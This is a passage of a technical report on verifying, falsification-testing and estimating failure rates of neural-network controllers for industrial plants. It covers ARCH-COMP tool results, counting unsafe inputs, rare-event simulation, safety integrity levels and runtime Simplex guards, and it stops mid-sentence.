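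Each of these questions involves one decision, so the solver needs only one copy of the network, and the proof still covers unlimited time. Choosing the predicates is difficult because too few produce large groups that make each question about the network hard, while too many produce an unmanageable number of groups. In the 2022 version, a person had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automate the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts with no predicates, follows each apparent route to an unsafe state, and adds predicates whenever the route is impossible or the network would not take it.

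They tested 27 networks on puzzles with stacked blocks and sliding tiles, and on a transport task. The program proved 14 safe, found 6 unsafe and reached no result for the other 7 within 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv also found the same 6 unsafe, sometimes much faster, but did not prove any network safe.

Of the three tasks, the closest to industrial work is the transport task, in which a truck has to deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity. All three networks for this task were unsafe. Each could reach an unsafe state in a single step, which suggests a basic failure to learn the capacity limit rather than a rare combination of events.

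Running times rose steeply. For four blocks and hidden layers of 64 neurons, a proof took 82 seconds if the network ignored the cost of each move and almost seven hours if it took cost into account. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out a more basic limit: the method needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. Engineers may be able to write that model for a buffer, but hardly for a whole production line with breakdowns and rush orders.

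The method also assumes that the network always makes the same choice in the same state, but some networks choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles these by finding the lowest and highest probability of each action within a group of states. Randomness also changes the question about loops, because a robot that turns on the spot but moves forward one time in ten will almost certainly move forward eventually, yet has a 28% chance of still turning after twelve decisions.

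### From test domains to real robots

The proofs differ in how many decisions and how many scenes they cover.

| Network | Decisions covered | Scenes covered | Physical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot navigation (Amir and colleagues) | 1, 2 or 12 | All readings that fit the property | Yes, on the robot itself |
| Planning with tubes (Shen and Chou) | The length of the plan | The current scene | One arm, without measured success rates |
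| Decima (Wu and colleagues) | 1 or 5 | One queue at a time | No |
| Puzzles and transport (Vinzent and colleagues) | Unlimited | All starts that fit a stated condition | No |

There is little evidence on industrial arms. Shen and Chou ran their planner on a Kuka iiwa arm, which pushed the T-shaped block around a forbidden area while replanning about ten times a second. This shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real arm. However, the tool still works poorly for motion that involves a lot of contact, such as gripping, inserting and assembling.

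The Turtlebot trials are better evidence for mobile robots because they confirmed faults that the verifier had predicted. But the multi-step checks covered only turning on the spot, where the next sensor readings can be predicted almost entirely from the last. For a low-level controller, the plant equations allow this prediction at every step. When a robot without a map moves forward, its next readings depend on the room, so a proof covering several forward steps would need assumptions about room layouts.

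Moving obstacles make the problem even harder. The Turtlebot network receives distances but not speeds, so a parked forklift and one driving towards the robot can give it the same input. Amir and colleagues leave moving objects, and networks with a memory that might track them, to future work.

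## Searching for failures in simulation

Current methods cannot prove that many systems meet their requirements. The closed-loop tools need equations for the plant, and ARCH-COMP has tried them only on small networks. Some plants are available only as a simulator that an engineer can run but not read, for instance because it contains a supplier's compiled code. Falsification, an automated search for a run that violates the requirement, needs only a simulator it can run. It is also useful before attempting a proof, because a single violating run shows that the requirement does not hold. CORA, for example, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof.

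### Turning the requirement into a search

The search treats the safety margin as a quantity to minimise. It looks for

the smallest margin(x₀, w, d)

where x₀ is the starting state, w is the sequence of disturbances and d describes any faults, each within its allowed range. If the margin drops below zero, the search has found a counterexample.

Suppose the tank starts at 50 degrees and the fan fails for four minutes. If it fails after five minutes, the tank has cooled to 40 degrees and then climbs to 52, which leaves a margin of 8. If it fails after one minute, the tank climbs from 48 degrees to exactly 60, and the margin is 0. Both runs pass, but the margin is smaller when the fan fails earlier, so an earlier failure is worth trying. If the fan fails at the start, the tank reaches 62 degrees and the margin is −2.

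Before the search starts, a disturbance that varies over time has to be reduced to a few numbers. With one heat value for each minute of a two-hour run, the search has 120 numbers to choose. With one for each 20-minute block it has only six, but they cannot represent a two-minute surge. This choice can matter as much as the search method. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe the competition's falsification category, in which one benchmark is a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. Random testing needed 39 simulations on average to find a violation when the target position could change often, but 277 when the target had to stay constant within each of three segments.

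### Corners of the starting set

Two of the neural controllers in ARCH-COMP's verification category fail from a corner of their starting sets. In the double pendulum benchmark, a controller has to balance two linked rods upright. Both angles and both speeds start between 1.0 and 1.3, and the "more robust" controller has to keep all four between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach started a run from (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3) and found a violation within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. CROWN-Reach found its violation from the same corner.

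The airplane benchmark has six uncertain starting values (three speeds and three angles), each between 0 and 1. When all six are 1, the aircraft drifts past the sideways limit, 1 unit from where it starts, within seven control periods (0.7 seconds). According to the benchmark's equations, it starts this run already moving sideways at about 1.27 units per second.

Uniform random sampling rarely produces such starts. The chance that one value falls in the top tenth of its range is 1 in 10, so the chance that every value does is 1 in 10,000 for the pendulum and 1 in a million for the airplane. Trying every corner of the starting set takes only 16 simulations for the pendulum and 64 for the airplane. With 20 uncertain values, however, there are more than a million corners.

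Random sampling can still find these failures if the unsafe region extends well beyond the corner. CORA falsified both benchmarks after starting with random runs, so the violations are probably not confined to a tiny region.

A car benchmark in the falsification category is much harder for random sampling. The car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake. The obvious way to break this limit is full throttle and no braking, which is a corner of the input space. When the inputs could change every five seconds, ten trials of random sampling, each with up to 1,500 simulations, found no violation. FalCAuN, which tries only three throttle settings and two brake settings, including the extremes, reported violations in all ten trials under the less restricted input rules.

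Corners are good candidates when the margin only rises or only falls as each quantity increases. Testing only the corners would miss the failure in the notched fan network, which gives the right command at both 40 and 60 degrees but fails near 44.5.

### Search methods

Random sampling needs no information about the system and cannot get stuck. The notch covers 0.6 of the 20 degrees between 40 and 60, so each random temperature has a 3% chance of landing in it. A hundred random tests would find it about 95% of the time, whereas the whole-degree tests always miss it. But random sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare.

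Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far. The model predicts the margin for untested inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then simulates an input with a low predicted margin or high uncertainty. This suits slow simulators because the method aims to get as much information as possible from each run. It works poorly when there are many inputs or when the margin jumps suddenly, as it can when a controller switches modes.

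When a simulator is slow, ARIsTEO fits a fast approximate model of the whole system, searches that model for failures and checks each one on the original. If a failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation.

Evolutionary search simulates a group of inputs, keeps those with the lowest margins and varies them to create new inputs. It needs only the margins, but it usually takes many simulations and can settle around a low margin that is not the lowest. Simulated annealing, which some other tools use, sometimes accepts an input with a higher margin to avoid getting stuck this way.

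Gradient search requires a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in each input would change the margin. It can adjust hundreds of inputs at once, but it stops where small changes have no effect. The notched fan network's output is flat at 42 degrees, so a search for a lower fan speed cannot progress from there, whereas a search starting at 44.3 degrees follows the slope directly to the fault. Engineers therefore run gradient searches from many starting points, but they can still miss faults, as they did with a third of the Turtlebot collision violations.

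Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a program that makes the controller fail. The program chooses a disturbance at each step and scores higher for causing failures and for choosing likely disturbances. Suppose the tank is at 50 degrees with the fan at full speed, so it loses 2 degrees a minute, and the extra heat in each minute follows a bell curve around zero. A ten-minute run is then more likely if the squares of the extra heat in each minute add up to a smaller total. To reach 60 degrees, the tank needs one minute with 12 extra degrees (a total of 144), five minutes with 4 (80) or ten minutes with 3 (90). The five-minute surge is the most likely of these failures and so the most useful to an engineer. The method needs a realistic probability for each disturbance, and training the program can take many simulations.

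CRLFal, a new entrant in 2026, also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards each step for how much it contributes to a violation, not for how likely it is. It found a violation of the car's speed limit in all ten trials, after an average of 31 simulations. It has no reported results for the neural controllers.

### Comparing methods on a neural controller

The magnet benchmark gives the clearest comparison on a neural controller. The target position takes three values between 1 and 3 over 40 seconds. Whenever the magnet is further from the target than the tolerance, it has to get back within the tolerance in at most two seconds and stay there for one second. The standard tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the target. A second version raises the 3% to 4%, which makes violations rarer. Each tool had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations.

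| Tool | Method | Successes, 3% | Mean simulations, 3% | Successes, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform sampling | 10 | 277 | 4 |
| ARIsTEO | Approximate model | 10 | 129 | 1 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with engineer's hints | 10 | 53 | – |
| ForeSee | Evolutionary search | 10 | 127 | 5 |
| GLLMPro | Language model | 10 | 158 | 10 |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 10 | 76 | 0 |

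ATheNA needed the fewest simulations in the standard version, but its developers had studied the model and configured the program to push a particular part of the input. ConBO-LS came second, but its result provides little evidence about Bayesian optimisation because the tool samples 100 points before the optimiser starts. Its median was 83 simulations, so in at least half of the trials it found the violation before any optimisation. It also shares one budget among all the requirements for a model, which may have contributed to its failure on the 4% version.

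Only GLLMPro reliably broke the 4% version. It gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the margins from earlier runs, then simulates the inputs that GPT-5 suggests. It also broke the car's speed limit on its first simulation in all ten trials. However, GPT-5 may have seen material about both benchmarks during training, because they are based on public models and the prompts keep the original signal names. A plant's private simulator would be a fairer test.

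Ten trials are also too few to separate ForeSee's 5 successes from random sampling's 4. Khandait and colleagues name no winner because no tool had a definite advantage over all the others. An engineer with a fast simulator could reasonably start with random samples and corners, then try at least two guided methods.

### Using reachability to narrow the search

A search can skip any region already proved safe. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this to control programs with several branches, such as "if the tank is nearly full, open the outlet". One of its test programs, a water tank controller, has four branches, so ten steps allow more than a million sequences of branches.

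RampoNN first uses an SMT solver to find the range of commands each branch can give. It then pushes sets of states through a neural network that models the plant, and bounds the safety margin for each sequence. If the lower bound is above zero, RampoNN discards the sequence and everything that could follow from it. S-TaLiRo, an ordinary falsification tool, then searches the remaining sequences. Tsujio and colleagues report that this cut the time to find faults by up to 98.27%.

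The method depends on tight bounds, so the team used networks built from Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound than ReLUs. For a large model of a car engine, the set computed for the Bernstein network had about 20 times the volume of the sampled one, compared with about 18,700 times for a ReLU network of similar size. The paper's text describes the Bernstein set as only 19% larger than the sampled one, but the volumes in its results table do not support that. In tests of the whole method, the ReLU version could discard almost nothing, and its search ran out of time.

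The controllers in these tests were ordinary programs, not neural networks. A ReLU network has far too many on-off patterns to treat each one as a branch, so an engineer would first have to use a network verifier to group its commands into a few ranges. The neural plant model also needs a reliable error bound, or RampoNN may discard a sequence that is unsafe in the real plant.

### Neuron coverage and scenario coverage

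Test engineers usually want to know how much of the system their tests have covered. Neuron coverage, which comes from testing image networks, is the share of neurons that at least one test has switched on. In the notched fan network, a single test at 60 degrees switches on all five neurons and produces the correct output, so it achieves 100% coverage without detecting the notch.

A stricter measure counts how many of the neurons' on-off patterns the tests cover. The notched network has six patterns, and testing all of them would reveal the fault because two occur only inside the notch. Covering every pattern is infeasible for networks with hundreds of neurons. Pattern coverage also doesn't account for the physics of the tank, so it would still be complete if the incoming heat doubled and the fan could no longer keep the tank below 60 degrees.

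Scenario coverage measures which operating conditions the tests have included. For the tank, an engineer might list four ranges of starting temperature, three levels of incoming heat and three fan faults, which makes 36 combinations. Testing each combination would catch the overheating if the list included the higher heat level. The tests could still miss the notch, because one test in each temperature range is unlikely to land there. Scenario coverage is probably the better guide for a controller, but a high score means little if the list omits a dangerous condition.

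In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found that measuring test completeness was one of five main research themes. Interest in this theme does not show that high neuron coverage predicts fewer failures in a controller. Going by Khandait and colleagues' descriptions, none of the eight falsification tools in the 2026 competition relies on neuron coverage.

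### Testing with the real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real industrial controller runs its program while a computer simulates the plant. The computer supplies the sensor signals and reads the controller's commands, so the controller behaves as if it were connected to the plant. The test can reveal faults that a test of the trained network alone would miss, such as the rounding that stops the thermostat network from ever starting the fan. Engineers can also delay a message, disconnect a sensor or overload the processor without endangering anyone.

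These tests are slow because they run in real time. A single trial of 1,500 magnet runs, each lasting 40 seconds, would take almost 17 hours, and 1,500 two-hour runs of the tank would take 125 days. It makes sense to search in a fast simulator and use the hardware only for the most dangerous runs, the runs with the smallest margins, and a sample of ordinary runs.

### What to do with a counterexample

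The first step is to replay the counterexample with an independent program. In the falsification competition, the organisers' checker rejected some inputs for an engine benchmark because the results file had rounded throttle angles slightly below 61.2 degrees up to exactly 61.2, which the rules forbade. In 2025, the checker also failed to confirm several magnet violations that people found correct when they inspected them by hand. CORA repeats each violating run with reachability analysis because ordinary simulation has small numerical errors.

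Replaying a simulated failure requires the exact network, simulator version, time step, inputs and any random seed used. Zhang and Li found that researchers had put little effort into repeatability, and that no paper in their review focused on precisely defined test configurations.

The next step is to find the cause. An engineer can replace the network with the safest command and rerun the same case. If the tank still overheats with the fan at full speed, the cause is the fan's capacity or the operating conditions, and retraining won't help. If full speed prevents the failure, the network is the likely cause. The requirement may also be at fault. The airplane's angles must stay at or below 1, but the starting set allows them to begin at 1, so some runs start with no margin.

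If the network is at fault, engineers can add the failing state and others near it to the training data, with the correct commands. Adding only 44.5 degrees to the fan network's data might split the notch into two narrower ones. As with the Turtlebot networks, retraining can also damage behaviour that was correct, so engineers have to check that the new network handles all the old counterexamples correctly, search again for failures and redo any earlier proofs.

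Tsujio and colleagues illustrate this cycle with an ordinary engine controller. RampoNN found a fault in the first version in 40 seconds. The developer added a branch for high speeds, which removed that fault but created another in the switch between branches. RampoNN found the second fault in about a minute. After another correction, it ran for 17 minutes and found no more faults.

### When the search finds nothing

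A search that finds no failure does not prove that the system is safe. One of the competition's benchmarks is a steam condenser whose recurrent neural network controller must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. No tool found a violation in 2026. One method, Part-X, also estimates the share of the input space that leads to failure. Its 95% upper bound on that share was zero when the tools could choose the shape of the input signal.

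Yet *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) reports that a tool called FReaK found a violation for the condenser in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average, and that the organisers' checker confirmed them. FReaK fits an approximate model to the simulations, computes its reachable set and tries the run with the smallest margin on the original. Every other tool with results for the condenser in 2025 failed to find a violation, and FReaK did not take part in 2026.

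Part-X's estimate may have been correct for the signals it covered, since the tools did not have to describe the input in the same way. But an engineer who relied on that estimate would have approved a controller with a known failure.

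## Measuring how often and how badly the controller fails

Engineers use several measures of how often and how badly a controller fails, and a controller can do well on one and badly on another. Part-X's estimate for the condenser does not measure how often the controller will fail in service or how much harm each failure will do.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proved or unproved | Whether a verifier settled the property | An unproved controller may be dangerous, or safe with loose bounds |
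| Share proved safe | The part of the operating region that a proof covers | The plant may spend most of its time in the rest |
| Violation rate | The share of inputs for which the network breaks a property | Every input has the same weight, however often it occurs |
| Worst safety margin | How far the worst known run went past the limit | A search may miss a worse run, and the margin gives no frequency |
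| Probability of failure per run | The share of runs that break the requirement | It depends on how long a run lasts and how it starts |
| Dangerous failures per hour | How often dangerous failures occur in operation | Low rates take too long to measure directly |
| Severity | The harm that each failure does | It depends on someone's judgement and gives no frequency |

### Why performance scores are not safety measures

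Researchers often report a controller's average reward, tracking error or success rate. A dangerous controller can score well on all three, because a few disasters barely change an average taken over long periods of normal operation.

Suppose one controller keeps the tank 0.1 degrees from its 36-degree target except for ten minutes each year, when the tank is at 62 degrees. Its average error is 0.1005 degrees. A second controller is always 1 degree off. The first controller's average error is about a tenth of the second's, but only the first breaks the 60-degree limit.

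An average reward also lets good performance offset an accident. If a controller earns 1 point for each minute near the target and loses 1,000 for overheating, it can overheat once a day and still earn about 440 points a day. A controller that never overheats but is near the target for only seven hours a day earns 420.

A success rate treats all failures alike, so a robot that arrives late counts the same as one that hits somebody. Almost all the Turtlebot networks violated a safety property despite their high success rates.

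### Counting unsafe inputs

A verifier's counterexample may be the only unsafe input or one of billions. For this reason, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a proof of safety for a learned controller as a complete answer, but a counterexample as too little information about how vulnerable the network is.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore ask for the violation rate:

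violation rate = volume of unsafe inputs ÷ volume of all inputs that the property covers

The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If the region contains only one kind, it needs no further checking. If it contains both, the program cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. It then adds up the inputs in the unsafe regions. In a small example with two input variables, rounded to hundredths, it counted 8,951 unsafe inputs out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%.

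Counting all of a network's counterexamples is probably harder than finding one. The problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT formula. An exact count took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs.

The team's approximate method, CountingProVe, counts the unsafe inputs in only one small piece of the region at a time. It samples some unsafe inputs and cuts the region so that about half of the samples lie on each side. It then picks a side at random and repeats the process there until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. If every cut split the unsafe inputs evenly, doubling the final count once per cut would give the total.

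Since the cuts are rarely even, the program lowers each estimate by about 1.4%, repeats the whole procedure 350 times and keeps the lowest result. This result has a less than 1% chance of being too high, however badly the program chose its cuts. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) also shows where the safe inputs are. Its program, ε-ProVe, draws n random inputs from a piece of the region and labels the piece safe if all n are safe. If only a share R of the piece were safe, the probability that all n inputs are safe would be Rⁿ. With R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, this is about 2 in 100 million. The program can therefore label thousands of pieces and keep an overall confidence of 99.9%. But up to 0.5% of each "safe" piece may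 still be unsafe, so the label is weaker than a proof.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) calculate bounds on the probability of failure that hold with certainty. Their program adds the probability of each piece of the input space it proves safe to one total and the probability of each piece it proves unsafe to another. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided pieces, and it shrinks as the program splits them. The table compares results for one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, checked against a property that many of them violate.

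| Method | Violation rate | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 1.43% | Certain | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Boetius and colleagues | 0.17–2.92% | Certain | 10 seconds |
| Boetius and colleagues | 0.61–2.26% | Certain | 1 minute |
| Boetius and colleagues | 1.12–1.75% | Certain | 1 hour |
| ε-ProVe | At most 3.61% | 99.9% confidence | 65 seconds |

The exact count also had the advantage of a more powerful computer. For most purposes, the one-minute result is probably good enough.

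Plain sampling is more competitive than these papers suggest. For another ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. Sampling one million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 0.75%, with a statistical error of about 0.02 percentage points. Sampling is usually the better starting point for an engineer who only wants to know what share of inputs is unsafe. The other methods are worthwhile when the engineer needs certainty, needs to know where the unsafe inputs are, or suspects that they are too rare for sampling to find.

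Some tools instead prove that at least a given share of the inputs is safe. *PREMAP* (2024) reports proving in 12 seconds that a controller balancing a pole pushes the right way in at least 90% of a set of states. For a lunar lander that has to fire its main engine to slow down, reaching 90% took 429 seconds. The rest is undecided, and some or all of it may be safe. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) notes that estimating the proved volume by random sampling is not itself a proof. Its algorithm uses such an estimate only to decide when an exact calculation is worth doing.

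### Why unsafe volume is not frequency

A controller steers the plant towards some states and away from others, so a small unsafe region can matter more than a large one. Suppose the original fan network wrongly turns the fan off between 35.95 and 36.05 degrees. This band covers only 0.17% of the range from 0 to 60 degrees, but the controller steers the tank towards 36. Each time the temperature enters the band, the tank warms to about 39 degrees. The controller then halves the distance to 36 every minute, so the temperature is back in the band six minutes later. The network therefore gives the wrong command at one reading in seven, or 14% of the time.

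The notch between 44.2 and 44.8 degrees covers 1% of the same range, six times as much. But a tank that starts at 50 degrees is at 46 after two minutes and 44 after three, so it never enters the notch.

An engineer can weight each input realistically by recording the states the plant visits. Boetius and colleagues' method accepts many input distributions besides the uniform one. But the recorded states are valid only for the controller in use at the time, because a retrained network may take the plant to different states.

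Measuring the probability of failure over whole runs accounts for how the controller steers the system. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) treats the probability of a run as determined by where runs start and what the controller does. It then samples runs to bound the level of violations with a stated confidence.

### What failure-free hours can show

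Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no failure in n hours is

e^(−λn)

If the controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n. So n hours without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

Even if nothing dangerous happened during the 840-hour trial at Yokkaichi, the upper bound is 0.0036 failures per hour, or one every 280 hours. Four years of routine production without a failure would lower it to about 0.000086 per hour, or one every 16 months. The true rate may be far lower, but the operating record is not enough to show that.

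To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, one machine would have to run for 3 × 10⁷ hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the rate after n hours from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the time needed to 5,400 years. A thousand machines could accumulate 3 × 10⁷ hours in less than three and a half years, but if they all run the same network on the same recipe in similar weather, they mostly repeat the same test.

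Simulations can run faster than real time, but rare failures still need a great many of them. If the probability of failure per run is p, the relative error after N runs is about

1/√(Np)

Estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires about N = 10⁸ simulations, enough to produce 100 failures on average. At one second per simulation, this would take a single computer more than three years.

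### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in the plant. It corrects for this by weighting each failing run by its probability in the plant divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose the tank overheats only if three independent faults, each with a probability of 1%, occur in the same run. The probability of overheating is then one in a million. If an engineer simulates each fault with a probability of 50% instead, one run in eight fails. The engineer weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, so the average over all runs is still one in a million. Estimating the probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 700 simulations instead of 100 million.

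So few simulations are enough because the engineer already knew what causes the failure. Suppose the tank also overheats when a valve sticks, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the engineer leaves that probability unchanged in the simulations. The 700 simulations will then almost certainly not include a stuck valve. The estimate will look precise, but the true probability of overheating will be eleven times the estimate.

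For a learned controller, the dangerous disturbances are usually unknown and depend on what has already happened in the run. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a program to choose a suitable distribution of disturbances for each state. They combine several such distributions to reduce the risk of missing a type of failure. They report more accurate estimates than several other methods on a control task. This result is evidence that the approach can work, but it doesn't show that savings as large as the one in the tank example are realistic for an industrial controller.

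### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more likely ones. For the tank, the levels could be peak temperatures of 45, 50, 55 and 60 degrees. The probability of reaching 60 is the probability of reaching 45, times the probability that a run that reached 45 also reaches 50, and so on up to 60. *ARES* (2016), which adapts the idea to planning, writes this as a product of intermediate probabilities.

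*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to a vehicle controller, using a score that, like the safety margin, is based on temporal logic. The program simulates a set of runs and discards those whose score did not fall below the first threshold. It replaces them with copies of the surviving runs and simulates each copy again from partway through, so that the copies diverge. It then repeats this with lower thresholds until it reaches violations.

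With six levels that each have a probability of 10%, the overall probability is one in a million. If the copied runs were independent, about 5,400 runs per level would estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%. That is 32,400 runs in total, about 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs. In practice the reduction is smaller because copies of the same run resemble each other.

The method also needs a score that falls as the system approaches failure. The score barely falls before a sudden fault like the notch, so the program may discard runs that were about to reach it. If all the randomness is in the starting state, a copied run repeats the original unless the program changes the copy's starting state.

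### What a simulated rate implies for the plant

A failure rate estimated in simulation holds only for the simulator's plant model and disturbances. Conformance testing can check the range of the model's errors, but the failure rate also depends on how often each error or disturbance occurs, especially the extreme ones.

Suppose the tank fails when a heat surge is more than five standard deviations above normal. If surges follow a bell curve, the probability of this is about 3 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineer thought, the probability is almost ten times higher. A year of measurements may not be enough to rule out such an error, since almost all of them come from the middle of the curve.

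Failures that the simulator leaves out need a separate allowance:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of events outside the model

If a blocked pipe puts the plant in a state the model doesn't cover once every 100,000 hours, the total failure rate can be as high as about 10⁻⁵ per hour, even if the simulated rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Further simulation with the same model won't lower this upper bound.

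Engineers can test part of the calculation on events that are common enough to observe. If the simulator predicts that the tank will pass 45 degrees once a month but the tank does so every week, they have no reason to trust the predicted rate for 60 degrees. Agreement at 45 degrees is encouraging, but the tank may reach 60 for different reasons.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past results to set a limit that a new result will probably respect. It doesn't require a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Engineers could record the peak temperature in 99 runs of the tank and sort the peaks from lowest to highest. The next run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of peaking no higher than the 95th value. With n runs and an allowed error of α, the limit is the value in position

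(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means the old runs and the new one must be so alike that their order makes no difference. Successive readings within a run don't meet this assumption because each depends on the last, so engineers should treat a whole run as one result. A new season, a worn fan or a retrained network can also break it.

The 95% is an average over all conditions. If one run in twenty takes place on a hot afternoon, the limit could be wrong on every hot afternoon and the 95% figure would still be correct. Lowering the allowed error rate from 5% to one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded runs. Conformal prediction is therefore more useful for moderate probabilities, such as a 99% limit on a vision network's largest error in a run, than for showing that accidents are extremely rare.

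### Failure rates and safety integrity levels

PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For a safety function that works continuously, the international standard IEC 61508 links ranges of PFH to four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column gives the time one machine would have to run without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the upper end of the range.

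| Level | PFH | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

These ranges apply to the whole safety function, including its sensors, computer and valves, so a network could account for only part of the allowed failure rate. A SIL requires more than a suitable PFH, since the standard also sets requirements for development.

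Engineers disagree about whether a failure rate makes sense for a neural network. A relay fails at random as it ages, and engineers can use data from thousands of relays to measure how often. But a network with fixed weights behaves deterministically, as Zhang and Li point out. Its faults are systematic, meaning they are present from the start.

If every batch in the tank starts at 50 degrees, the notch never causes an error. But if someone raises the starting temperature to 50.5, the tank passes through 48.5 and 46.5 and lands exactly on 44.5, so the network gives a wrong command in every batch. A failure-free record from the old batches would not show how often the network fails in the new ones.

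Redundancy doesn't help in the usual way either. Two independent relays that each fail to respond once in 10,000 demands will both fail about once in 100 million, but two copies of the same network will make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and Zhang and Li found no study in their review that focused on defending against it.

Defenders of failure rates reply that even if the network is deterministic, its inputs vary unpredictably with weather, raw materials and sensor noise. The plant therefore meets conditions that trigger a fault in the network at unpredictable times, and these failures have a frequency like any other event. Defenders can also argue that a safety decision needs some estimate of risk, because no one can prove most large controllers free of faults. Fink and colleagues accept either hard or probabilistic guarantees for critical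 controllers.

The disagreement is about whether anyone knows how the plant will be used and whether that use will stay the same. A failure rate is meaningful for a stated pattern of use and a fixed version of the network. It is much less reliable if the plant often changes its recipe or engineers retrain the network every few months. Even under ideal conditions, the running times in the table are too long for statistics alone to justify the higher levels. A network with a measured PFH of 10⁻⁷ in simulation therefore should not count as equivalent to a relay with the same PFH.

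### Severity

To measure a failure rate, engineers also have to define "dangerous", because some failures do more harm than others. Suppose a tank at 61 degrees spoils a batch worth $10,000, while a tank at 90 degrees bursts and causes $100 million of damage. A hundred spoiled batches a year and one burst tank a century both cost $1 million a year on average. But a burst tank could also kill someone, so safety engineers usually set a separate tolerable frequency for each class of harm instead of relying on average cost alone.

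The safety margin is −1 for the spoiled batch and −30 for the burst tank. It indicates severity only roughly, because harm doesn't rise steadily with temperature.

*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) includes severity in the check of the network itself. An engineer defines levels between safe and unsafe commands. The team tested this on a simulated robot that follows a person. When the person walks towards it, the robot should back away quickly in a straight line, but backing away slowly while turning is tolerable.

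In this situation, a bright patch in the robot's camera image or slight noise across its inputs led to tolerable commands, while a patch of failed pixels led to unsafe ones. An ordinary check would have reported all three as unsafe. The levels let an engineer see that the failed pixels need attention first.

The levels depend on the engineer's judgement, and they grade the command rather than its consequences. Backing away slowly may be tolerable if the person is strolling but cause a collision if they are running, so the engineer still has to simulate the whole encounter to find out how serious the failure is.

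## Guarding the controller while it runs

Many networks are too large to prove safe, and no realistic number of failure-free hours would show that they meet the higher safety levels. An alternative is to add a runtime guard, a simpler, trusted component that checks the network's commands during operation and overrides or corrects the dangerous ones. The safety argument then depends on the guard, so the network no longer has to be trusted.

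### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. An advanced controller, here the network, normally runs the plant. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

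The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup keeps the plant within its limits from that state onward. A tank at 58 degrees is within its limit of 60 but may not be recoverable if the backup takes time to work. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key difficulty in designing such a system.

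### When to switch

Give the tank an emergency fan that takes two minutes to start and then cools the tank by 2 degrees a minute. The main fan may be off during those two minutes, so the tank can warm by 6 degrees. It is therefore recoverable at 54 degrees or below. The controller reads the temperature once a minute, so the decision module must also allow for one more minute under the network's command u. The network may keep control only if

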